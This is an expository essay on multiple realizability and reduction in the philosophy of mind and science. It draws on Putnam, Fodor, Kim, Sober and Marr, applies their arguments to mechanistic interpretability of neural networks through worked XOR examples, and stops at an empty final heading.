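# Multiple realizability and whether mechanisms fully explain what AI systems do

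## What do "multiple realizability" and "mechanistic explanation" mean?

Multiple realizability is the possibility that different kinds of underlying machinery carry out the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea in the philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam, who used it in a 1967 argument about pain. Humans, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems differ so much that pain is probably not the same physical state in all of them. Philosophers have argued ever since about what this means for reduction, the project of using the laws and facts of a lower-level science, such as neuroscience, to derive or explain those of a higher-level one, such as psychology.

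The same issue now arises for artificial neural networks. The procedures they follow come from training, not from a programmer, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they are. Mechanistic interpretability research explains neural networks by finding the internal causal mechanisms behind their behaviour, and its researchers generally expect that knowing the mechanism will help them understand the behaviour. Multiple realizability gives some reason to doubt this. If two networks do the same thing by different mechanisms, a description of either mechanism leaves out what the two have in common, which may explain something by itself.

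### Functional kinds and their realizers

A functional kind is a category whose members belong to it because of what they do, regardless of what they are made of. Mousetraps are a stock example. A sprung bar, a tray of glue and a bucket with a tilting lid have little in common physically, but each is a mousetrap because it catches mice. Adders, the circuits that add numbers, are also a functional kind. According to functionalism, so is pain, which is whatever inner state typically results from injury and leads to crying out, nursing the wound and looking for relief. The realizer of a functional property is the particular lower-level state or mechanism that gives a system that property, such as the spring and bar in one mousetrap or the glue in another.

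Not every physical difference makes a second realizer. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, requires realizers to be "relevantly different" and gives memory as a probable case, since humans remember with the hippocampus and bees with structures called mushroom bodies. Water, by contrast, is not multiply realized, because everything that is water is H2O and vice versa. Two mousetraps from the same factory, one with a steel bar and one with a brass bar, differ physically, but hardly anyone would say that they catch mice in two different ways. There is no agreed rule for deciding which differences are relevant, so a sceptic can deny that a famous example is a case of multiple realization.

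Multiple realizability means that multiple realization is possible, whether or not it actually occurs. For example, a silicon android in pain would be a second realizer of pain, so if such an android is possible, pain is multiply realizable even if nobody ever builds one. This possibility refutes the claim that pain is identical to a certain brain state, provided that such identities hold necessarily. But scientists can't learn anything about the animals in their laboratories from the possibility alone. For that reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, metaphysicians have mostly discussed what could realize a mental state, while philosophers closer to the brain sciences have looked for actual cases.

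The literature also relies throughout on a distinction between types and tokens. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens, because the numeral 1 occurs twice. Likewise, two people who believe that it is raining have the same type of belief, but each has a separate token of it. Every token mousetrap is a physical object, but it does not follow that the type *mousetrap* matches any type that a physicist would recognise. Multiple realizability is a reason to think that it does not.

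### Marr's cash register

To distinguish higher and lower levels, people in cognitive science and AI most often use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr illustrates it with a supermarket cash register.

The register adds prices. Addition has the same properties however the numbers are written: order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that brings the sum back to zero. Marr explains why the register adds prices instead of multiplying them by appealing to rules that people already accept about bills. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing. These rules correspond to the properties of addition, and Marr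 calls it a theorem that they define the operation. Strictly, they don't quite define it, because addition that wraps around at a fixed total, as hours do on a clock, also satisfies all four rules. The argument needs a further premise to exclude it. Marr calls an account of what a device computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute, a computational theory. It belongs to the computational level, the top level of his scheme.

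The algorithmic level describes how the device performs its task. Any adding machine needs a way of representing numbers and a procedure for working on those representations. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice makes some procedures easy and others very hard. Multiplication, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. The usual procedure for adding Arabic numerals starts with the rightmost digits and carries when the sum exceeds nine. Even within one notation, there are often several algorithms for the same task, some faster and some more tolerant of small errors.

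The implementation level describes the physical device that runs the algorithm. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm that a cash register runs in wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method and is built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

Multiple realizability therefore appears twice in the scheme, since several algorithms can compute one function and several devices can run one algorithm. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, so some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. The physical machinery of the eye mostly explains the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb. A neural circuit with two stable states must be part of the explanation for the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations.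 But Marr remarks that few people would be content with an explanation that never mentioned that the drawing has two equally plausible readings as a solid object.

According to *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, an essay on mechanistic explanation, Marr wanted to recast the search for mechanisms, not oppose it. On its reading, the computational level specifies the phenomenon for which researchers then seek a mechanism. Philosophers of science call this phenomenon the explanandum, meaning what an explanation is meant to explain.

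### Weights, activations and circuits

The building block of a neural network is the unit, which computes one number from several. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function; these are the terms of *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of lecture slides by Jurafsky and Martin. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero:

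ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that they are called hidden because the training examples show what the output layer should produce but not what any hidden layer should do. The learning algorithm has to determine that, and this freedom makes multiple realization in neural networks a real possibility.

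Weights and biases stay fixed once training is over, whereas activations change with every input. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the network learns parameters (the weights and biases) that implement an algorithm, and the algorithm transforms activations step by step into an output. Large language models have the same division between fixed parameters and changing activations, though they also have other kinds of components, notably attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

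Many units respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers usually look for features instead of studying only single units. The word "feature" has two meanings, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing. It can mean something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, or the property of the input that this internal item represents, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a sentence. A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. To test such a claim, they often use ablation, which means removing or neutralizing a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what changes.

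### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A mechanistic explanation shows how parts, their activities and their organization produce a behaviour. For example, a heated metal rod grows longer because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and their average spacing increases. Citing the law that metals expand on heating, each at its own rate, also explains why the rod grows, but this explanation isn't mechanistic because it doesn't describe what happens inside the rod. A mechanistic explanation also suggests where to intervene, which Williams and colleagues count among its chief virtues. They add that mechanisms nest. A neuron's firing may be a simple activity in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, no single level is *the* mechanistic one. A method called causal abstraction is meant to specify exactly when a simple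 description and a detailed one capture the same causal structure.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field more narrowly, by four conditions that an explanation of a network has to meet. It must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network alone. A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). A chatbot is a larger system, with software that picks tokens from those probabilities, adds instructions and may call a search engine. Explaining a chatbot's good exam result by citing the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is a system-level explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that whole systems could conceivably be studied mechanistically and that the restriction to models reflects how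 the field happened to develop. The restriction still has a drawback, since people deal with systems and hardly ever with bare models.

An explanation is *ontic* if the things it mentions are real, as far as anyone can tell. Suppose a pen falls off a desk and somebody explains that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation has the right causal form, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with epistemic ones, which help a person predict or understand something using idealizations that may not correspond to anything in the system.

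A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. It is true that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms, and tungsten atoms are real, but this statement doesn't qualify because it describes no process. The requirement also excludes explanations by correlation (ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks), by general law, and by purpose (the heart exists to pump blood).

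An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability researchers as naturalists who make conjectures about a network and try to refute them, and their criteria for representation show how a conjecture could be refuted. If a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, then removing the information about that property should make the network worse at tasks that depend on it. If performance doesn't drop, that is evidence against the claim that the pattern represents the property.

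Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes explanations that appeal to laws or purposes, the kinds that defenders of higher-level science want to protect. They say that they attach no value judgement to the word "mechanistic" and that other kinds of interpretability may be useful. Their definition defines a field of research but leaves open how much of an AI system's behaviour that field can explain.

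### One function and three small networks

The function XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if and only if the inputs differ. It has a place in the history of the subject because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute it. Two hidden units are enough, however. Network A, which is the solution that *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives, and network B, an alternative of the same size, are:

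A(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1)

B(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Each network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and they differ only in their weights and biases. Network A uses the sum of the inputs. Its hidden unit h1 equals that sum, and h2 is active only when the sum exceeds 1. The output weight of −2 on h2 then cancels h1's contribution. Network B uses the difference between the inputs. Its h1 is active when x is larger, and its h2 when y is larger. The table gives the hidden activations and output for all four input pairs, along with the output after h2 is ablated.

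| Input (x, y) | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | A without h2 | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output | B without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns agree, so comparing outputs on these four inputs cannot tell the networks apart, but ablating h2 can. Without h2, network A fails only at (1, 1), where it gives 2 instead of 0, and network B fails only at (0, 1), where it gives 0 instead of 1. The hidden columns show why no renaming or rescaling of units would turn one network into the other. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations in A but different ones in B, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce different activations in A but identical ones in B.

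The networks also give different outputs on some inputs that XOR does not cover. At x = y = 0.5, network A computes ReLU(1) − 2·ReLU(0) = 1, while network B computes ReLU(0) + ReLU(0) = 0. If x and y range over all values between 0 and 1, the networks agree when at least one input is exactly 0 or 1, and A gives the larger output everywhere else. The claim that A and B do the same thing is therefore true only relative to a set of inputs, and anyone who wants to predict a network's output outside that set has to know which mechanism it uses.

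Now take network A, double everything that goes into each hidden unit, and halve the output weights. The result is network C:

C(x, y) = ½·ReLU(2x + 2y) − ReLU(2x + 2y − 2)

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so C's halved output weights cancel the change exactly, and C gives the same output as A for every pair of numbers. Both give 1 at x = y = 0.5, and both wrongly give 2 at (1, 1) if the second hidden unit is removed. C's weights differ from A's and its hidden activations are twice as large, but few people would call it a different mechanism, just as few would if a brass bar replaced the steel one.

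In Marr's terms, A and B share a computational description but use different algorithms, while A and C share both. This distinction is hard to capture in a formal criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to a network to the extent that the intermediate values it gives closely match the network's own activations at each layer; matching outputs is not enough. By that standard, a description of B is not a faithful explanation of A, which seems right. But taken literally, the standard also counts against using a description of A to explain C, since every hidden value is off by a factor of two. The standard needs to allow for differences that do not matter, which again raises the question of what counts as "relevantly different".

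People wrote networks A, B and C by hand, so by themselves these networks show only that XOR has more than one realizer. According to the textbook chapter, gradient descent, the usual training method, could find the chapter's solution or other equivalent ones, depending on the initial weights. Which mechanisms training produces in larger networks is an empirical question.

### What it could mean for mechanisms to exhaust explanation

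The claim that mechanisms fully explain what an AI system does could mean any of three things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that the mechanism fixes the behaviour. There is little doubt that this holds for a neural network, because the weights and the input together determine a single output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accordingly describe a network's properties as supervening on low-level mathematical facts, meaning that the properties cannot differ unless those facts do. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because the surrounding software picks tokens at random according to the network's probabilities. Even opponents of reduction can accept the parallel claim about minds. Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1974 against reducing psychology to physics, did not dispute that every event psychology deals with is a physical event.

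A stronger claim is that someone with enough time could in principle derive the behaviour from the mechanism. For network A, the table above is such a derivation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that, for a large network, a complete record of the computation on one input amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They add that such a record is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also covers only that one input. General truths about what a network does may be harder to derive from its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this difficulty to the unsettled question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics, though they think it can be overcome for networks. Fodor's argument against reduction concerns derivations of this general kind, from the laws of one science to those of another.

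The most demanding claim is that describing the mechanism answers every good question about the behaviour. The dispute is mainly about this claim, and a person can reject it while accepting the other two. If somebody asks why network A gives 0 at (1, 1), the weights supply a full answer: h1 contributes 2, and h2 takes 2 away. But somebody could also ask why A and B, which work so differently inside, give the same outputs on all four inputs. A correct description of both mechanisms could still leave out that both sets of weights are there because someone wanted a network that computes XOR. Marr's question about why the register adds instead of multiplying is similar, because the answer depends on what shoppers owe, which no wiring diagram shows. A defender of the claim may reply that these questions are about where a device came from or what it is for, and that its behaviour, once it exists,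 needs no explanation beyond its workings. Whether this reply succeeds depends on which questions count as questions about the behaviour.

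## Does multiple realizability stop higher-level laws from being reduced to lower-level ones?

Philosophers have drawn two easily confused conclusions from multiple realizability. Putnam argued in 1967 that pain is not the same thing as any brain state. Fodor argued in 1974 that the laws of sciences such as psychology and economics do not reduce to the laws of physics. Someone can accept Putnam's conclusion about what pain is and still reject Fodor's conclusion about what can be derived from physics.

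### Putnam's argument about pain

In *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam treats "pain is a brain state" as an empirical hypothesis. People can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Likewise, pain could be a brain state even though people can know they are in pain without knowing anything about their neurons. Putnam objects instead that the hypothesis is too strong.

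A defender of the theory that psychological states are brain states has to find one physical-chemical state that a creature is in whenever it feels pain and never otherwise. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of this state, and the brain of any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain must be incapable of it. The identity is also supposed to be a law of nature, so it has to hold for any extraterrestrial that feels pain. Because the theory covers every psychological state, it is false if even one of them, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thinks it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a case.

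The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three lines:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, and the second premise is hard to deny once one grants that identities hold necessarily.

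The first premise is the one that needs evidence, and Putnam admits that it could be false. Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, from different kinds of cells, yet he regards the eyes' structure as virtually identical. Evolution might also have converged on a single physical state for pain. Some later critics deny that the supposed realizers of mental states differ in any relevant way.

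Putnam hypothesises that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He models an organism as a machine described by a table. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. It doesn't specify what the machine is made of. He thinks this hypothesis is more plausible partly because people recognise hunger or thirst in other species by behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar organisation than of similar chemistry. He also thinks psychologists are more likely than neurophysiologists to find laws that hold across species.

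### Reduction one domain at a time

David Lewis replied in 1969 that the first premise and the identity theory only seem to conflict. In his analogy, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "there is only one winning lottery number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" sound inconsistent. They are consistent if the first means one number per week, the second is about this week and the third is about last week. "There is only one physical realization of pain" likewise needs the qualifier "per type of nervous system", so pain can be one state in humans and another in molluscs.

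Jaegwon Kim generalized this idea in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). On his account, every creature with a mental property belongs to some physical structure type, and within that type the mental property occurs exactly when a certain physical property does. Human pain could therefore reduce to a state of human brains, and reptilian pain to a state of reptilian brains. Philosophers call these local reductions.

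The usual precedent is temperature, which is realized differently in different systems even though the reduction of thermodynamics to the mechanics of particles is a textbook success. In a gas, temperature is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in a lattice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as mean *maximal* kinetic energy. It is something else in a plasma, whose molecules have broken apart, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Temperature is also multiply realized within a single container of gas, since indefinitely many arrangements of positions and speeds have the same mean energy.

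But this precedent doesn't clearly favour going domain by domain, because physicists also have a general definition of temperature that covers gases, solids and plasmas. It is based on how much a system's entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit its overall state) increases when the system gains a little energy. The example may instead favour a reply that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* lists separately: seemingly unrelated realizers may turn out to belong to one broader physical type.

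Local reduction also faces objections. Brains differ from person to person, and a single brain can change. If the patch of motor cortex that controls the thumb is damaged, for example, neighbouring cells can take over its function. Ronald Endicott has objected that kinds narrow enough to escape multiple realizability may be too narrow for matching them to physical states to count as reduction. Ned Block has objected that local reductions don't explain what all pains have in common. Kim answers that they all satisfy the same functional description. That may be right, but it means that a human in pain and an octopus in pain share a role, not a type of neural state. Local reductions therefore allow human pain and octopus pain each to be identified with a type of neural state, but they don't refute Putnam's conclusion about pain in general.

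### Fodor's argument about laws

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, begins by separating two doctrines that he thinks people confuse. He accepts the first, that every event any science deals with is a physical event and falls under the laws of physics. He rejects the second, that every law of the special sciences (his term for all sciences other than basic physics) reduces to a law of physics.

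Suppose that a higher-level science contains the law "if P then Q", meaning that events of kind P bring about events of kind Q. The classical way to reduce it uses a lower-level law, "if A then B", and two bridge laws, which contain terms from both sciences:

- Something is P if and only if it is A.
- Something is Q if and only if it is B.

Anything that is P is then A, so it brings about B, which is Q. The higher-level law follows.

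Fodor takes this account to require that the bridges themselves be laws, and he holds that laws connect natural kinds, by which he roughly means categories that figure in the laws of some science. Being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is a real property of many things, but it isn't a natural kind because no science has laws about it. This explains kinds by laws and laws by kinds, and Fodor admits that he doesn't know how to avoid the circularity.

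His main example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is worth more in itself, people hoard the more valuable kind and it disappears from circulation. Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, gives the example of people hoarding gold in Germany in the 1920s, after the government issued large quantities of paper money.

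To reduce Gresham's law to physics in the classical way, somebody would have to find a physical kind that matches *monetary exchange*. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. The bridge therefore has to be a disjunction, a list joined by "or":

P if and only if A1 or A2 or … or An

Fodor allows that each item on the list may have a law of its own, "if Ai then Bi", where the Bs are realizers of Q, but he denies that the whole list is a natural kind of physics. At the end of history, an immortal physicist could perhaps write a physical description that fitted every monetary exchange that had ever taken place, but could only establish the match by checking each one. A law would also have to cover the exchanges that could have happened but didn't. Fodor writes that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if a natural kind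 of physics did match monetary exchange.

Fodor doesn't think joining laws with "or" makes another law. This is his reply to the objection that if every "if Ai then Bi" is a law, then "if A1 or A2 or … or An, then B1 or B2 or … or Bn" should be a law too, because it follows by logic. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis and that friction causes heat. But he doesn't think it is a law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat, although the statement is true.

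Fodor's account also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions. If one realizer of P does not lead to any realizer of Q, "if P then Q" fails in that case, and the lower-level science can explain why. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then they could no longer generalize about money.

Fodor thinks the real point of reduction is to make clear the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and that scientists can do this without matching each higher-level kind to a lower-level one. He also expected AI to supply counterexamples to the classical view, because a computer might fall under psychological kinds without falling under any neurological ones. He remarks that nobody had meant the unity of science to be refuted by the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs.

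### Do bridges have to run both ways?

Fodor took the classical account from a 1961 book by Ernest Nagel. In 1979 Robert Richardson objected that Nagel's account needs only one-way bridges, which give a lower-level condition sufficient for the higher-level kind. A bridge such as "If A1 then P" can be true even if P has other realizers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that this reply doesn't seem to help the identity theory, since a sufficient condition for pain need not be pain.

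It doesn't quite deliver the higher-level law either. "If A1 then B1" and "if B1 then Q" imply that everything with A1 brings about Q, but not that everything with P does, because P may have an unlisted realizer that doesn't bring about Q. The unrestricted law also requires the premise that everything with P has one of the As. This premise runs in only one direction, so Richardson is right that a full "if and only if" is unnecessary, but it still contains the long disjunction. Whether reduction succeeds therefore depends on what, if anything, is wrong with disjunctions.

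### Kim's jade dilemma

Putnam considered defining the disjunction of two brain states as a single physical state, but said only that this "does not have to be taken seriously". Kim complains that Fodor's phrase "wildly disjunctive" likewise names a problem without explaining it. He then offers his own explanation and uses it to argue against Fodor.

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If millions of jade samples have all been green, but every one of them was jadeite, they give us no reason to expect the next piece of nephrite to be green. Laws are normally projectible, which means that observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. "Jade is green" isn't projectible, because it combines two separate laws, one about jadeite and one about nephrite, and the samples are evidence only for the first.

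If disjunctions were projectible in general, evidence about one kind of thing would too easily confirm claims about another. Observations of green emeralds would confirm "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", which implies that all ravens are green. Kim objects to disjunctions only when the items they join are too dissimilar. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but we can still generalize about emeralds because those from both places are alike in the ways that matter.

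As a matter of law, pain occurs exactly when one of its realizers does, so pain and the list of its realizers should either both be fit to appear in laws or both be too mixed. If both are fit, Fodor's objection to the disjunctive bridge fails. Kim thinks it is more plausible that both are too mixed. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This is true because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it to be true of Martians whose brains are wired differently. Psychology would then break up into a theory of human pain, a theory of reptilian pain and so on, just as the theory of jade is only the theory of jadeite plus the theory of nephrite. Kim agrees with Fodor that pain in general doesn't reduce to a physical kind, but he concludes that there is no unified science of pain, whereas Fodor concluded that there is an independent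 one.

The dilemma is stronger for some kinds than for others. Gresham's law looks safer than the law about anxiety, because people would rather part with the less valuable kind of money, whatever either kind is made of. Nothing similar connects jadeite with nephrite. So a kind with very different realizers can support induction if something explains why they behave alike. For Gresham's law, that explanation comes from the psychology of the people who use the money. Psychology is a lower-level science than economics, so the explanation that defends the law against Kim's argument also partly explains the law at a lower level.

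Fodor replied in *Special sciences* (1997), a sequel to his earlier article. According to Loewer, Fodor held that confirmation depends on the terms in which scientists state a claim, not only on what those terms apply to. Evidence can therefore support a generalization about pain without supporting the same generalization about the list of realizers. Fodor also held that philosophers don't get to decide whether there are laws about pain. He took the success of the special sciences as evidence that very different mechanisms do produce reliable higher-level regularities, though he admitted that he had no idea why.

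The point about confirmation holds only while scientists don't know the full list of realizers. *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) argues that once somebody knows that P and the list are equivalent as a matter of law, any probabilistic theory of evidence that uses this knowledge has to treat them alike. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block grants that Kim has argued persuasively that the multiple realizability argument is flawed, but thinks much of the case against reductionism survives.

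Loewer has a different objection to Fodor, which is that higher-level laws over and above the laws of physics would be redundant. Imagine two worlds with the same physical facts and physical laws, where Gresham's law is an extra law over and above physics in only the first. Because money is always physically realized, the same people hoard the same coins in both worlds. The same things would also have happened in both if the government had never issued paper money. Economists in both collect the same evidence and make equally good predictions. The extra law makes a difference only to what would happen if the laws of physics were different, and no experiment can test that. Loewer accepts that economics has its own concepts, evidence and methods, and he agrees with Fodor that classical reduction has failed. But he thinks the facts and laws of physics make the laws of economics hold.

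### Deriving the law from its realizers

Sober asks what is wrong with the following derivation:

1. If Ai then Bi (for each i from 1 to n).
2. So if A1 or A2 or … or An, then B1 or B2 or … or Bn.
3. P if and only if A1 or A2 or … or An.
4. Q if and only if B1 or B2 or … or Bn.
5. So if P then Q.

Fodor can accept every line of the derivation. He objects that lines 2, 3 and 4 are disjunctive and therefore not laws, and that reducing a law requires deriving it from laws alone. Sober sees no reason why this should stop the derivation from explaining line 5. If the premises hold as a matter of natural necessity, so does the conclusion. He says his sense of mystery subsides when he considers the derivation, even though it is "peppered with the word 'or'".

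It also isn't obvious that laws cannot be disjunctive. At a certain pressure, water boils at any temperature above 100°C, so it boils at 101°C, or 102°C, and so on. "Above 100°C" is shorthand for that list, but a single letter could equally well stand for the list of realizers of money. A defender of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same kind of process at all these temperatures, whereas wampum and cheques work in physically different ways. Sober accepts this difference but doesn't see why it would stop a disjunctive statement from being a law. Fodor's remaining argument is that without the ban on disjunctions he would have no account of what a natural kind is. Sober compares this to Pascal's wager because it gives a motive for accepting the ban but no evidence that the ban is correct.

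Some opponents of reduction say that the list of realizers is open-ended, so nobody could ever complete line 3. The derivation fails if there is no complete list, but Sober points out that multiple realizability alone doesn't imply that there is none. If the list exists and scientists just don't know all of it, the derivation is possible in principle, though they can't carry it out today. This is a modest success, because no one has such a list for pain or money.

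Many higher-level laws are about probabilities, and here the lower level can add something. Suppose that P is smoking, Q is lung cancer, and all cigarette smoke contains exactly one of two carcinogens, A1 and A2. Then:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A1) · Pr(A1 | P) + Pr(Q | A2) · Pr(A2 | P)

The risk for smokers in general is an average of the two risks, weighted by how common each carcinogen is. To take invented numbers, suppose that A1 gives a smoker a 20% chance of cancer and A2 a 4% chance, and that three-quarters of smokers inhale A1. The overall risk is then 16%. If manufacturers changed the mix to half and half, the overall risk would fall to 12%, although neither substance had become safer. Someone who knew only the higher-level figure couldn't explain the change. Sober doubts that such a figure expresses a law, if laws have to hold at all times.

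Anti-reductionists usually accept that the physical facts at a given time determine the higher-level facts at that time. Sober uses this premise to argue against them about single events. Given a complete physical description of the world now, adding higher-level facts doesn't change the probability of any later event. If causes explain events, physics is then complete in a way that no other science is. Putnam later used the example of a peg and a board to argue that lower-level accounts of single events can still be bad explanations, but Sober disputes this too.

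### The emergency call

Another argument for higher-level science doesn't depend on any theory of laws. In 1984, the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car accident, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. Almost anyone can predict that the next digit will be another 1, because the pedestrian has seen an emergency, knows the emergency number and wants help. A physiological account would connect one way of learning the number, and one way of noticing an emergency, to one sequence of muscle contractions. But people can learn the number, notice an accident or press the keys in unlimited ways, and these may have nothing in common physiologically. Pylyshyn concluded that researchers who work only at the physiological level will miss the generalization.

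Physiological explanations probably would miss the generalization, but they could still explain each instance. A complete physical account of this pedestrian would predict the movement of the finger. But it would lack the concept of calling for help, which groups this movement with a different movement by somebody else. Loewer similarly imagines a demon that knows the whole physical state of Germany in the 1920s and can calculate what will follow. The demon might not realize that the result is the disappearance of gold coins. But if it also knew which physical states realize which economic ones, it could check that every realizer of the cause leads to a realizer of the effect, at least for a law without exceptions.

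Sober distinguishes describing a regularity from explaining it. The realizers on a list may have nothing physical in common, just as listing pineapples with prime numbers doesn't give them anything interesting in common. So we may need psychology to state what all the emergency calls share, but a lower-level science might still explain that fact once it is stated. Patricia Churchland has also suggested that neuroscientists may develop their own functional concepts, at a level between single neurons and psychology, that apply to many different brains. Neuroscience might then be able to state the lost generalization itself.

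### Different kinds, explained from below

Multiple realizability is better evidence that higher-level kinds are not identical to lower-level kinds (ontological autonomy) than that lower-level sciences cannot explain higher-level laws. Putnam's argument for the first claim needs only one mental kind with two relevantly different realizers, and the local reductions of Lewis and Kim don't undermine his conclusion about the general kind. Fodor's argument for the second claim also needs a ban on disjunctive laws and the assumption that a derivation with disjunctive premises explains nothing, and neither has much independent support. Pylyshyn's example is better evidence that researchers can study higher-level kinds without studying the lower level (methodological autonomy), a separate claim that Loewer also accepts.

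In the example of the two XOR networks, the list of realizers is short enough to write out. Computing XOR is not the same as having network A's weights, because network B computes XOR with different weights. But someone who has derived both networks' outputs from their weights can explain, from the lower level alone, why both give 0 at (1, 1). The explanation has two unrelated parts, but Fodor's argument does not show that this stops it from being an explanation.

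## Can a true lower-level explanation answer the wrong question?

Someone may accept that physics could in principle derive every higher-level regularity and still doubt that the derivations would be good explanations. Putnam gave the best-known example in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). He was writing for people who worry that science will show their behaviour to be "really explained by something mechanical", and he argued that this cannot happen. He also argued that it makes no difference whether minds consist of matter or of soul-stuff, so his example uses an ordinary material object.

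### Putnam's peg

A board has two holes, a square one 1 inch on each side and a round one 1 inch across. A rigid cube 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. The cube is slightly narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of each face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole. Tilting the cube doesn't help, because any flat slice through its centre has an area of at least about 0.88 square inches, and the round hole has an area of only 0.79.

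In principle, a physicist could instead describe every particle in the cube and the board, and calculate that the cube will pass through one hole and not the other. Putnam denied that this calculation explains the result. According to Sober, he objected that it includes too much irrelevant detail, since the particles could have been different in countless ways without affecting the outcome, as long as the cube and the holes kept their dimensions. Putnam didn't mind whether people called the calculation a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all, but he insisted that its badness was objective. He argued that one aim of science is to find laws, so a more general explanation is better. The geometrical explanation is more general because it covers cubes of oak, steel and hard plastic, not just the one cube in the calculation.

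In an earlier version of the argument, from 1973, Putnam claimed as a point of logic that deducing a system's behaviour from a description of its particles is not the same as explaining it. Andrew Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism* (1974), replies that a reductionist can accept this, because reduction requires only a derivation, whether or not it is revealing. A reductionist could also say that the particle calculation explains the result without being revealing.

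Putnam's peg argument may not need multiple realizability as a premise, though it is usually discussed as an argument from it. Sober points to a footnote in which Putnam says that identifying mental states with physical ones would have no explanatory value in psychology even if only ordinary protoplasm could have a human psychology. By the same reasoning, the particle calculation would be a bad explanation even if pegs could be made only of oak. On this reading, Putnam objects to the calculation's irrelevant detail, and the number of realizers has little to do with his objection.

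### Is too much detail a fault?

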